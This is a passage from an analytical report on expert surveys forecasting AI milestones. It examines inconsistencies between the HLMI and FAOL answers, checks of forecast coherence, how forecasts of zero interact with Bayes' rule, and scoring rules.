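| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | FAOL later by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In 2023 the organisers put the HLMI question to 1,714 randomly chosen participants and the FAOL question to 774 others, so no individual gave both dates. The two groups might therefore disagree without anyone having contradicted themselves.

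Random assignment rules that out as a full explanation. Chance decided which question each researcher got, as it did with the two question formats, so each group's average estimates what all the researchers would have said. If every researcher had answered both questions on separate occasions, read the definitions as written and respected the implication, each would have given FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI of arriving within 20 years. The average for FAOL would then have been at least as high too.

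Adamczewski reports those averages for people who answered in the fixed-years format. The mean probability of arrival within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. Both groups answered in the same format about the same number of years, and the averages required no curve fitting. Each group had several hundred people, so sampling noise could not plausibly produce a 22-point gap.

The percentiles give a rough minimum for how many researchers would contradict themselves. About 85% of the HLMI group gave at least a 4% chance of HLMI within 20 years, while at least half of the FAOL group gave FAOL a chance of 2% or less. If these shares hold for the researchers as a whole, at least 85% + 50% − 100% = 35% of them would have given HLMI 4% or more and FAOL 2% or less. The true share could be much higher. However, some researchers might have noticed the problem and changed an answer if they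 had seen the two questions side by side.

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know what accounts for it, but they offer some possibilities. One is that only people asked about HLMI were told to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, so those asked about FAOL may have allowed for wars or other disasters. Suppose that everyone gave the same chance of such a disruption, and that it would rule out FAOL within 20 years. To bring 34.7% down to 12.3%, they would have to put that chance at about 65%. It is hard to believe that most AI researchers think such a severe disruption to science is that likely within two decades.

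The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation for the gap. Before reaching FAOL, participants gave forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and say when that would happen, so they already had a hard case in mind when they reached FAOL. People asked about "every task" had no such prompt and may have pictured ordinary tasks. This could explain much of the gap, but the answers are still inconsistent, because the definition of HLMI also includes every task in that last occupation.

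Another possible explanation is that participants see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions suggest. Someone might think that a head teacher's job is more than a collection of tasks, and that machines could master every task on the list without being able to run a school. This person would deny that HLMI implies FAOL, so their answers would be coherent. However, answers to another ESPAI question make it doubtful that this view is common enough to explain the gap. The median respondent to that question gave a 60% chance that AI will be vastly better than humans at all professions 30 years after HLMI. The typical respondent therefore does not seem to expect a gap of seven decades between machines that can do every task and machines that can do every occupation.

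In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi instead suggests that people may expect society to keep at least one job for humans. But both definitions tell participants to ignore aspects of the work for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. Anyone who based her answer on that expectation therefore misread the question. Her beliefs wouldn't contradict each other, but her answer wouldn't be a forecast of FAOL.

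The FAOL block in ESPAI allows a more direct test. FAOL requires every occupation to be automatable, so each person's probability for FAOL by a given year should be no higher than her probability for surgeons, or for the occupation she named as one of the last to become automatable. A higher probability for FAOL would contradict her other answers in the same questionnaire. The survey's data are public, so anyone could count these contradictions.

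### How much belief is left to measure?

Some critics doubt the numbers themselves because the gap is so large. thezvi thinks the contrast between 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL makes no sense, and proposes treating the HLMI date as what researchers really think and using the FAOL date only for comparison with other answers to the same wording. A reader who commented on the post suggested that respondents don't take such surveys seriously and that their answers express which camp they feel part of.

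The case for discarding FAOL is weak. ESPAI also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance they had seen their own area cover during their careers. Grace and colleagues extrapolated from these answers and got a median of 19 years to human level, which supports discarding FAOL because it is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But the extrapolation covers one area at a time, and HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level. The order of the questions is even a reason to trust the HLMI answers less, because the people asked about FAOL had thought harder about what would be difficult for machines.

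thezvi finds a similar contradiction in the 2023 answers about extinction. Random groups answered three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Within the next 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |
| At any time | 16.2% | 5% |
| At any time, because humans fail to control advanced AI | 19.4% | 10% |

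The first two means are in the right order. The third is not, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. Adding a detail makes a story easier to imagine, and people rate it as more probable when it must be less probable. The means differ by only 3 points, though, and some of that may be noise. The medians exaggerate the gap because, as thezvi points out, almost nobody answers 7%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of the group answers 10% or more.

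An answer can seem absurd without being a contradiction. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after HLMI. thezvi thinks it would be vastly better on the first day, which may well be right. But "better" does not imply "vastly better", so the median answer doesn't break any rule of probability. To call it a mistake, we need an argument about how AI will develop.

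The survey's organisers have always been open about the discrepancies. When AI Impacts presented the 2023 results, it remarked that the HLMI and FAOL questions had got very different answers "as always". Its methodology FAQ explains that it asks about several topics in more than one way to find out whether the wording matters. AI Impacts recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates, and argues that governments have to act on somebody's guesses about AI in any case. When several wordings give similar answers, the organisers treat what those answers have in common as the finding, such as the median of at least 5% on every extinction question.

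We can apply the same approach to timelines. The averaged 2023 curves give a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. So under either wording, the average forecast puts at least a 10% chance on machines being able to do all human work by 2037. A minority of respondents who gave high probabilities raise this average considerably, since the median FAOL answer for the next 20 years was only 2%. The 50% date is less useful. Knowing only that it lies somewhere between 2047 and 2116 would do little to help a government plan its schools or pensions.

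Defenders also argue that the direction of change can be trusted even if the dates can't. AI Impacts put "sooner than we thought" in the title of its 2024 results, and the HLMI and FAOL dates both moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. But between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later.

Adamczewski prefers to combine the two questions, partly because he found that other writers quote the HLMI date far more often and that separate results let people choose the one they like. His combined curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. He also recommends showing how much experts disagree. For 2048, the middle half of their estimates range from 1% to 60%. Like the least-squares repair, combining the questions settles on a value between two answers in the wrong order, so if one group misunderstood its question, half of the resulting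 error remains. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining them is an improvement.

### Asking forecasters to look again

A survey can also catch contradictions while there is still time to correct them. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did this with 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They then forecast economic outcomes, such as the growth of gross domestic product (GDP), for 2030 and 2050, both overall and under each scenario. This let the organisers check the conditional forecasts against the unconditional ones.

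Besides checking that the scenario probabilities added up to 100%, the organisers flagged an answer if:

- the overall forecast was far from the average of the three scenario forecasts, weighted by their probabilities;
- the overall forecast was outside the range of the three scenario forecasts;
- the forecast for moderate progress did not lie between those for slow and rapid progress;
- AI progress pushed the outcome in the opposite direction from the one that more than 85% of participants expected;
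- AI progress pushed the outcome in different directions in 2030 and 2050;
- the value was implausible, such as annual GDP growth above 30%;
- unemployment and the shares of three kinds of employment added up to more than 100%.

Several of these are not rules of probability. A person can coherently expect moderate progress to raise employment and rapid progress to lower it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to find out whether unusual answers were intentional. They emailed the experts and superforecasters, explained each rule and listed the flagged answers. Participants could revise their answers or leave them unchanged, and those who spent a long time on this could receive an extra $50. Telling people that nearly everyone else disagrees with them may lead them to change a sincere forecast to fit in.

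The organisers excluded forecasts only for breaking the rule about the range. If someone's overall forecast was still outside the range of her scenario forecasts, they dropped all her forecasts of that outcome for that year. They had a good reason to rely on this rule rather than the weighted average, because participants were giving medians. The median of a mixture of scenarios need not equal the weighted average of the scenarios' medians, but it must lie within their range.

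For two of the outcomes, the sample sizes before and after filtering show how many people failed the check. A person counts as kept here only if her forecasts for both years passed.

| Group | Took part | Kept for GDP growth | Kept for labour force participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 64 | 60 |
| AI experts | 52 | 47 | 47 |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 | 34 |
| General public | 401 | 261 | 226 |

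Among the experts and superforecasters together, 8% failed the check for GDP growth and 11% failed it for labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. For the public, the figures were 35% and 44%. The comparison favours the experts because the organisers did not give the public a chance to revise their answers.

Together, revision and filtering changed the group results only slightly. The economists' median forecast for GDP growth stayed at 2.5% for both years. Their forecast for 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%. The GDP growth forecasts that changed most were those for 2050 under rapid progress, which fell from 4.5% to 4.0% among superforecasters and from 5.0% to 4.5% among the public.

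This result offers only limited reassurance to anyone who uses expert medians. A median barely moves when a tenth of the sample drops out, unless nearly all of those people were on the same side of it. The checks were also lenient. As published, the weighted-average rule flags an answer only if the discrepancy is more than five times the overall forecast. A person who expected growth of 2.5% overall would have passed unless her scenario forecasts averaged more than 15% or less than −10%. The study therefore shows that its results did not depend on the worst contradictions, but smaller ones, like a forecast of 50% where 38% is correct, could still be common.

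The results also can't settle the dispute over HLMI and FAOL. Removing a few people who give incoherent answers helps when most of the group is coherent. But in ESPAI, at least a third of researchers appear to put the two events in the wrong order, and dropping them would leave a very different sample.

### Are coherent forecasters more accurate?

De Finetti's theorem compares an incoherent forecast with a corrected, coherent version of the same forecast. It doesn't establish whether people who contradict themselves less also know more about the future, which is an empirical question.

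The largest test used forecasts of the 2008 US presidential election. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) used nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people. Many of the questions concerned logically complex events, such as one candidate winning two particular states, so people had many chances to contradict themselves. The researchers adjusted the whole set of estimates until it was coherent. When they gave more weight to people whose answers had needed less adjustment, the forecasts were more accurate than either a simple average or an adjustment that weighted everyone equally. This suggests that the more coherent people also tended to be better informed.

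Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) got a similar result in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*. They asked people extra questions that were logically related to the main ones, then used the answers to correct each person's probabilities and decide how much weight to give that person. In two studies, this improved on a simple average by up to 30%.

Correcting contradictory probabilities seems to help professionals too. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked intelligence analysts to assign probabilities to several mutually exclusive hypotheses. These often didn't add up to 100%. Adjusting them so that they did, then averaging across analysts, cut the mean error by 61%, although much of the gain may have come from the averaging.

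In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues found comparable evidence for AI systems that make forecasts. They measured how much guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against a system's contradictory probabilities. Systems that allowed less profit tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

None of these studies tested forecasts decades ahead, where even well-informed people may be guessing. In Karger and colleagues' study, the superforecasters failed the range check about as often as the economists did, which is a weak reason not to rely on coherence to pick out good forecasters. The study had only 38 superforecasters, so a modest difference would be hard to detect.

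It is also easy to be coherent without knowing anything about the subject. A person who applies the four rules mechanically can give a coherent timeline for a technology she has never heard of. Someone who answers 0% for every date this century passes every check on dates and keeps a perfect score until the milestone arrives.

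## Forecasts of zero for events that then happened

A forecaster who gives a milestone a 0% chance of arriving by 2030 can't use Bayes' rule to raise that to 5% a year later, although a rise from 20% to 25% would be unremarkable. If she had given the news that changed her mind a probability above zero, the rule requires her forecast for the milestone to stay at 0%. If she had given the news a probability of zero too, the rule gives no answer.

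### Zero for the hypothesis

Let M again be the claim that the milestone arrives by 2030, and E the news. The conditional probability is

P(M | E) = P(M and E) / P(E)

"M and E" cannot happen without M, so its probability can't exceed P(M), which is zero. If P(E) is above zero, dividing P(M and E) by P(E) gives zero, so her new forecast is 0%. In odds, she starts at 0 to 1, and multiplying 0 by any likelihood ratio gives 0.

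Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 0% chance, and gives an AI system a 19% chance of passing a hard engineering test. If the system passes, her forecast for the event should stay at 0%. Ten more results of the same kind would make no difference, provided she gave the whole series some positive probability. When another researcher moved from 5% to 25%, a critic had to argue about how informative the evidence was. If this forecaster moves up from 0%, a critic only has to show that she had not ruled the news out.

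A forecaster who gives M a 0% chance this year and 5% next year can't justify the change with Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence, because the rule takes a weighted average of P(M | E) and P(M | not E), and both are zero. She also can't justify it by appealing to evidence she is unable to put into words. Her present forecast should equal the average of the forecasts she thinks she may hold next year, since otherwise she could predict the direction of her own revision. Because forecasts can't be negative, that average can be 0% only if she gives no probability to holding a positive one, so she had in effect ruled out her later 5%.

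### Zero for the evidence

Suppose the milestone arrives in March 2028, and the forecaster wants to update another forecast, such as the chance that machines can do every occupation by 2040. She needs P(every occupation by 2040 | M), but the numerator and denominator of the fraction are both zero. Dividing 0 by 0 is undefined because any number multiplied by 0 gives 0, so she could answer 5% or 95% without contradicting the formula.

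The same thing can happen before the milestone arrives. If she had given the engineering test itself a 0% chance of a pass, then P(M | pass) is also 0/0, and conditionalisation neither forbids nor supports her move from 0% to 5%. This defence is seldom believable, because a year of AI news consists mostly of benchmark scores, new products and company announcements, and few people could honestly claim to have thought any of them impossible. A forecaster who literally meant 0% and then moved to 5% on ordinary news violated conditionalisation.

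### Cromwell's rule

To avoid this problem, the statistician Dennis Lindley recommended never giving a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except a logical falsehood or a logical truth. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 letter asking the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley suggested giving even the theory that the moon is made of green cheese a small probability, perhaps 1 in a million, because otherwise an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change your mind. If the samples were a billion times more likely under the cheese theory than otherwise, someone who started at 1 in a million would end up with odds of about 1,000 to 1 in its favour.

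The rule applies to nearly every question in the surveys, because the arrival of an AI milestone by a given date is hardly ever logically impossible, however improbable it may be. The rule doesn't determine how small the probability should be, so forecasters who give 1% and 1 in a billion both follow it, despite holding very different beliefs.

A smooth timeline doesn't break the rule, even though it gives probability zero to every exact instant, including the one when the milestone arrives. Nobody learns the exact instant. People learn the day or the hour, which had a positive probability, so Bayes' rule still works. On the invented curve from the start of this report, the 2030s have a 35% chance of containing the arrival. That averages about 1 in 10,000 for each day and 1 in 250,000 for each hour, and the probability shrinks towards zero as the interval does. But a forecaster whose curve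 stays at zero until the end of 2030 has given zero to every hour, day and month before then. If she learns that the milestone arrived in that period, Bayes' rule leaves her with 0/0.

A forecast of 100% has the same problem as a forecast of zero. Someone who is 100% sure that machines will be able to replace retail salespeople by 2073 has given zero probability to every later date and to "never". Under Bayes' rule, neither a world war nor a proof that the task is harder than anyone thought could lower her forecast, as long as she had given that event some chance of happening. If 2074 comes and machines still can't do the job, she can't use Bayes' rule to update her forecast.

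### How common are zeros?

The 2023 ESPAI data contain many forecasts of zero. In the fixed-years format, the median probability of FAOL within ten years was 0%. Adamczewski reports this figure to two decimal places, so at least half of the group must have entered zero or a number very close to it. That is roughly 190 researchers, since 774 people answered about FAOL and half of them saw this format. The 15th percentile was 0% even for FAOL within 50 years, so at least 15% of the group gave it no chance by 2073. If their answers were coherent, they also gave 0% for the two shorter periods.

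Zeros were less common for HLMI, but at least 15% of the people asked gave it no chance within ten years. More than a quarter of the answers about retail salespeople by 2073 were 100%. The organisers did not treat these answers as errors. Grace and colleagues removed 555 of 17,793 answers from the 2023 data because the probabilities fell as the dates got later, but they kept answers of 0%, 0%, 0% because those probabilities did not fall.

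XPT participants also gave zeros, though far fewer, on questions about human extinction. Seven of 163 forecasts for extinction caused by AI by 2100 were exactly zero, as were ten of 161 for extinction through nuclear war. Superforecasters gave 25 of the 31 zeros across four extinction questions. Participants could have entered very small probabilities instead, since some gave positive answers equivalent to about 1 in 8 trillion per year.

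None of these zeros has turned out wrong. The deadlines for the ESPAI answers run from 2033 to 2073, and a zero for human extinction could never be scored as wrong because no one would be alive to score it. To find forecasts of zero for events that then happened, we need individual answers to questions with known outcomes.

The published evaluations don't report individual forecasts of zero for events that then happened. Levermore (2023) judged that ten of the narrow tasks in the 2016 ESPAI, such as particular games and kinds of translation, had been achieved by March 2023, when the experts had expected nine. He scored the median forecast for each task and got a Brier score of 0.21. Making all the forecasts later by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and making them sooner by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29. The median forecasts were therefore reasonably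 well timed, but many individual experts could still have given a probability of zero.

The XPT results have the same limitation. The organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions by mid-2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, domain experts had assigned a probability of 25% to the result language models achieved, and superforecasters 7.2%. Both groups had given a low but positive probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. A group figure of 7.2% is not a zero forecast, and it doesn't show how many people in the group, if any, forecast zero.

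Nobody appears to have published a count of individual 0% forecasts on resolved AI questions. Someone could make one for ESPAI fairly easily, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) links to the full anonymised responses. These include about 250 answers for each of 39 tasks, around half of them in the fixed-years format. A forecast of 0% for "within ten years" fails as soon as somebody demonstrates the task, so some of these forecasts can be checked before 2033. For the 2016 survey, the ten-year deadline fell in 2026. If Levermore's judgements are right, anyone who gave 0% to one of his ten milestones was wrong.

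Only the failed zeros would be easy to count, because ESPAI asks when a task becomes feasible. A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but a task can be feasible without one. The organisers also kept every task from 2016 on the 2023 list, whether or not they thought AI had already done it. A researcher who gave 0% for a task that others considered finished was probably reading the task more strictly than they were. It would be fairest to start with tasks that AI clearly hadn't achieved by October 2023.

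### What a typed zero may mean

This matters much less if the people who typed 0% didn't mean it literally, and there are good reasons to think many didn't. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), a paper on how random noise could explain biases in probability judgements, reports that participants tend to answer in multiples of 5% or 10%. Someone who rounds to the nearest 5% will type 0% for any probability below 2.5%, and someone who rounds to the nearest 10% will do so for any probability below 5%.

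The FAOL medians are consistent with rounding. A power curve through the medians of 2% for 20 years and 10% for 50 years gives about 0.6% for ten years, which most people would round to zero. But the three medians may come from different people, so this doesn't show that any respondent rounded.

Others may use 0% to mean "negligible", a chance too small to affect anything they do. This is a looser form of rounding, with no fixed threshold. One person may call 1% negligible, and another may use the word only for chances below 1 in a million.

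Some respondents may also have entered 0% to dismiss the question because they think talk of full automation is silly. Only 7.6% of ESPAI's respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI or something similar would arrive, and the organisers estimate that the median person spent 16 minutes on the whole survey. However, participants could skip almost any question, which would have been an easier way to dismiss FAOL. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

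A few respondents may have misunderstood the answer boxes. In the 2023 data, Grace and colleagues found some whose three probabilities added up to 100% and who gave lower probabilities for later dates elsewhere in the survey. These respondents probably treated the three dates as separate periods and divided 100% among them. If so, 0% in the middle box would mean that the milestone won't arrive between the first date and the second.

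Finally, some people who forecast zero are certain. Dreksler and colleagues told respondents to their survey on subjective experience in AI systems that 0% means it is certain that something is not the case or will never occur. That instruction makes a typed zero better evidence of certainty, at least from respondents who read it. The wording is a little awkward for questions with a date, because a person can be certain that no AI system will have subjective experience by 2034 without believing that none ever will.

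Whether a later forecast of 5% was a reasonable update depends on what the forecaster meant by 0%. The table lists several beliefs that a person might report as 0%, with the likelihood ratio that would raise each to 5%. The last column shows the probability each belief would reach after much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 250.

| Belief behind the typed 0% | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 5% | Forecast after a likelihood ratio of 250 |
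|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 2.1 | 86% |
| 0.4% | 13 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 526 | 2.4% |
| 1 in a million | about 53,000 | 0.025% |
| Exactly 0% | none is enough | 0% |

In the second row, one forecaster rounded 0.4% down to 0%. Multiplying her odds of 0.4 to 99.6 by 250 gives 100 to 99.6, so she ends up near 50%. A colleague who also entered 0%, but meant exactly zero, stays at zero.

If a forecaster goes from 0% to 5%, a critic therefore can't tell whether she reacted sensibly to modest news or violated Bayes' rule. Her other answers can help. If she gave 0%, 5% and 30% for three successive dates, the zero is probably a rounded small number. If she gave 0% for all three, with the last date 50 years away, it is more likely both that she was certain and that she was dismissing the question.

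### Formats that hide zeros, and curves that create them

Participants can give a probability of zero only if the question format allows it. ESPAI's fixed-years questions allow it because participants type a percentage into a text box. The fixed-probabilities questions don't, because the lowest probability they ask about is 10%. If a participant answers that an event will reach a 10% chance in 40 years, her probability for the next ten years could be 3% or exactly zero.

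Some questions of this kind let respondents answer "never", which usually doesn't mean a probability of zero. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. For each of 10%, 50% and 90%, respondents either chose a year between 2012 and 5000 when the chance of the milestone would reach that level or ticked a box marked "never". Someone who ticked "never" for 90% could still believe that the milestone will probably arrive. Even someone who ticked it for 10% was only forecasting that the chance would stay below 10%.

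Surveys that offer ranges as answers also hide forecasts of zero. ESPAI asked how likely it is that AI doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold, and 23% of the 299 people who answered chose "quite unlikely (0–20%)". That range doesn't distinguish someone at 0%, who could never change her mind by Bayesian updating, from someone at 19%, who could after one good piece of evidence. The "1 in X" format doesn't allow an answer of zero, but it also affects the small probabilities people report.

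Analysts then add and remove forecasts of zero when they process the answers. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years. In 2022 they had used the latest year that any other respondent gave. They report that the exact value made no difference to the 2023 results, as we would expect, because any figure that large puts the date far outside any plotted period.

Fitting a smooth curve changes the answers further. A gamma curve is above zero at every future date, so the fit assigns a small positive chance to the first decade even for someone who answered 0% for ten years and 20% for 50 years. If she answered 0% for all three dates, curves with medians 200 and 2,000 years away can both match her answers almost perfectly, and her fitted timeline depends on which one the software picks.

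Fitting a curve to someone's answers can also turn doubt into near-certainty. Adamczewski describes a respondent who gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, while the gamma curve fitted to the answers gave 99.98% for the same date. The chance that it would take longer fell from one in ten to less than one in 4,000, a change in the odds by a factor of 777. The fitting method minimised squared differences between probabilities, which treats a gap of a few points near 100% as no worse than the same gap near 50%. Adamczewski recommends a logarithmic measure of error, which penalises false near-certainty heavily. By his informal estimate, the squared measure gives extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the responses, though the average curve for the whole group hardly changes.

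Computers can round extreme probabilities to exactly 0 or 1. Adamczewski found that for nearly every year he looked at, many people's fitted curves had values he could not distinguish from 0 or 1. Standard software can store a probability as small as 1 in a billion billion, but it stores one minus that number as exactly 1, so high probabilities are rounded to 1 sooner than low ones are rounded to 0. An analyst counting forecasts of 0% and 100% should use the numbers people typed, not the values of the fitted curves.

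### How much a failed zero costs

The Brier score, which uses squared error, barely distinguishes a forecast of zero from a forecast of a small probability. If the event happens, a forecast of 0% scores 1, and a forecast of 2% scores 0.98², or about 0.96. The logarithmic score, the other common choice, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

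| Forecast | Squared error if it happens | Logarithmic penalty if it happens | Squared error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | infinite | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 | 0.000001 |
| 0.4% | 0.992 | 5.5 | 0.000016 |
| 2% | 0.960 | 3.9 | 0.0004 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 2.3 | 0.01 |

Both scores are proper, but the logarithmic score penalizes rounding to zero far more. Someone who believes 2% and types 0% adds only 0.02², or 0.0004, to her expected squared error. Doing this on 2,500 questions adds as much expected loss as one completely wrong answer. Under the logarithmic score, a single rounded zero makes her expected penalty infinite.

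Squared error, which LEAP uses, gives panellists almost no financial reason to decide between 0% and 1% for an unlikely event. The logarithmic score has a different problem. A single forecast of 0% for an event that then happens makes a forecaster's average infinitely bad, however well she did on everything else, which is harsh if she was only rounding. Organisers can limit the penalty to 6.9 by treating any forecast below, say, 0.1% as 0.1%, but forecasters then have no reason to distinguish between chances below that minimum.

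The log score's infinite penalty captures something that squared error misses. A forecaster who gave the milestone a 2% chance was badly surprised when it arrived, but she can still use Bayes' rule to work out what it means for her other forecasts. A forecaster who gave it exactly zero can't, yet their squared-error scores differ by only 0.04.

### Can anyone revise a literal zero rationally?

A forecaster might insist that her 0% was exact and that her later 5% was still reasonable. Philosophers and statisticians have developed at least three arguments she could use to defend this position.

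One way to handle a forecast of zero is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. The ratio formula calculates them from unconditional probabilities, so it fails when it has to divide by zero. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi each developed systems in the 1950s that start from conditional probabilities. These let our forecaster give HLMI by 2030 a 0% chance and also hold that, if it did arrive by then, FAOL by 2040 would be 60% likely. If HLMI then arrives in 2028, she changes her forecast for FAOL by 2040 to 60%, the number she had already committed to.

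This works only when the evidence itself had probability zero. Popper's and Rényi's systems keep the rule that P(M and E) = P(E) × P(M | E), so if P(M) is zero and P(E) is not, P(M | E) must still be zero. They therefore can't justify a move from 0% to 5% after news that the forecaster had thought possible. The commitment is also hard to check. No AI survey asks people what they would believe if something they consider impossible happened, and a bet on the answer would not give them a reason to answer carefully, because they would be sure it would never take effect.

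A more popular defence is that the expert always kept some probability in reserve for explanations nobody had thought of yet. The philosopher Abner Shimony called this the catch-all hypothesis. Suppose she can describe two ways AI might develop, neither of which reaches the milestone by 2030. She gives the two a combined probability of 99% and keeps 1% for everything else. If a laboratory then invents a new way of training AI systems, she can assign part of the 1% to the hypothesis that the new method works, and update from there.

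Reserving 1% for the unforeseen is sensible, but it doesn't justify a forecast of exactly zero. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of the milestone by 2030 when something unforeseen is going on, her forecast should have been 1% × 10%, or 0.1%. She left the reserve out when she entered 0%. If she gave the milestone no chance even in that case, her forecast is still zero, and Bayesian updating can't raise it.

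The reserve also makes her updates nearly impossible to criticise, because she could use it to defend almost any new forecast after the event. To update on a surprising result, she has to estimate how probable the result was if the truth is something she had not thought of, and she has no real basis for that estimate. Suppose the result had a probability of 0.1% under each of the two hypotheses she could describe. If she guesses 1% under the reserve, the reserve rises from 1% to about 9%. If she guesses 50%, it rises to about 83%.

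She may instead say that she replaced her old model with a new one. Her 0% came from a model in which, for example, progress depended entirely on computer chips, which could not improve fast enough before 2045. A result that the model had ruled out then showed that it was wrong. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi have defended this as normal good practice, in which researchers fit a model, check it against the data, and replace it if the data look impossible under it.

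People who have been certain and wrong probably replace their model. This is not conditionalisation, and the arguments from betting and expected accuracy don't cover it. The old probabilities place no limit on the new ones, so a forecaster could move from zero to 50% as easily as to 5%. She may also count the same evidence twice, first as the reason for choosing the new model and then as support for it. She can reduce these problems by writing down in advance which results would make her abandon the model, and by testing the new one on results she did not use to build it.

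None of the three defences is a good reason to forecast zero, because they only cover how to recover afterwards. If the forecaster could imagine a result that would make her abandon her model, she wasn't certain of the model, and her forecast should have been above zero from the start.

### Handling small probabilities in a survey

Organisers can prevent most of the ambiguity by asking anyone who enters 0% or 100% whether they mean that the other outcome is impossible, mean that its chance is below a stated level such as 1 in 1,000, or would rather not give a number. The text box should accept decimals, and the instructions should mention this, because many people will assume that it takes only whole numbers. If the organisers repeat the survey, they should use the same follow-up question each time, because a change in wording may move people off zero.

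Data files should have separate columns for the typed answer, the follow-up and any replacement value, with blanks left blank. Publishing how many people gave exactly 0% and exactly 100% on each question would also help. Readers of the FAOL results can tell that at least half the group was at or near zero for the first decade only because the median happened to be there.

Some calculations require replacing every zero with a small number, called a floor. Whether the floor matters depends on how the results are then used. When ESPAI asked researchers how far their area had moved towards human level during their careers, three answered 0. Grace and colleagues changed these answers to about a billionth of a percent to avoid dividing by zero. On a straight-line extrapolation, someone with ten years in the field would then expect to wait about a trillion years. This was harmless because the headline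 result was a median, but it would have made a mean far too large.

A single forecast of zero would have ruined one of Adamczewski's averaging methods, so he tried a range of floors for the forecasts, each with a matching ceiling. The results varied so much with the choice of floor that he decided not to use the method for a headline figure.

The choice of floor, the small probability that replaces a forecast of zero, matters just as much when judging an update. If an analyst replaces 0% with 1%, a later answer of 5% requires a likelihood ratio of about 5, which a year of AI news could easily provide. With a floor of 0.1%, the required ratio is about 53, and with 0.01% it is about 526. Choosing a single floor therefore largely determines whether the forecaster appears to have overreacted. It is better to choose several floors before looking at the later answers and report the result for each.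 If a forecaster answers only in multiples of 5%, the safest way to record a zero is as "below 2.5%".

A floor can also introduce contradictions that weren't in the forecaster's answers. Applying the same floor to every date is safe because the probabilities still never fall as the deadline gets later, but applying it to mutually exclusive outcomes can make their probabilities add up to more than 100%. If someone gives 0%, 0% and 100% to three periods that cover all possibilities, replacing each zero with 1% brings the total to 102%. The analyst then has to take the extra two points from the third period, which also removes the forecaster's certainty about it.

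## What a forecast should do while the milestone has not arrived

In most years, a forecaster learns that the milestone still hasn't arrived, which is evidence that needs no interpretation. It is usually weak evidence, but she can use the probabilities she had already assigned to possible arrival dates to calculate exactly how it should change her forecast.

### Removing the years that have passed

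Suppose the date s passes without the milestone. She can now rule out every future in which it arrives by s. The remaining futures keep their relative probabilities, but these have to add up to 100% again. Her new probability of arrival by a later date t is therefore

P(T ≤ t | T > s) = [F(t) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)]

The hypothetical curve at the start of this report gave a 20% chance that the milestone would arrive by the end of 2035. If that date passes without the milestone, the forecaster subtracts 20 percentage points from each later cumulative probability and divides the result by 0.8.

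| By the end of | Original forecast | After no arrival by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 40% | 25% |
| 2045 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 2060 | 70% | 62.5% |
| 2100 | 85% | 81% |

The probability that the milestone arrives after 2100, or never arrives, rises from 15% to 19%. The median moves from 2045 to about 2053, the year when the original forecast's cumulative probability reaches 60%.

Non-arrival alone can't move the median earlier. If the milestone hasn't arrived by date s, the new median is the date at which the original cumulative curve F reaches [1 + F(s)]/2, because that point splits the remaining probability in half. This value is at least 50%, and the curve never falls, so the new median can't come before the old one. The same reasoning applies to the 10% and 90% dates. If a forecaster's median moves earlier during a year in which the milestone didn't arrive, she must have had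 some other reason to move it.

### Ten rolls of a die

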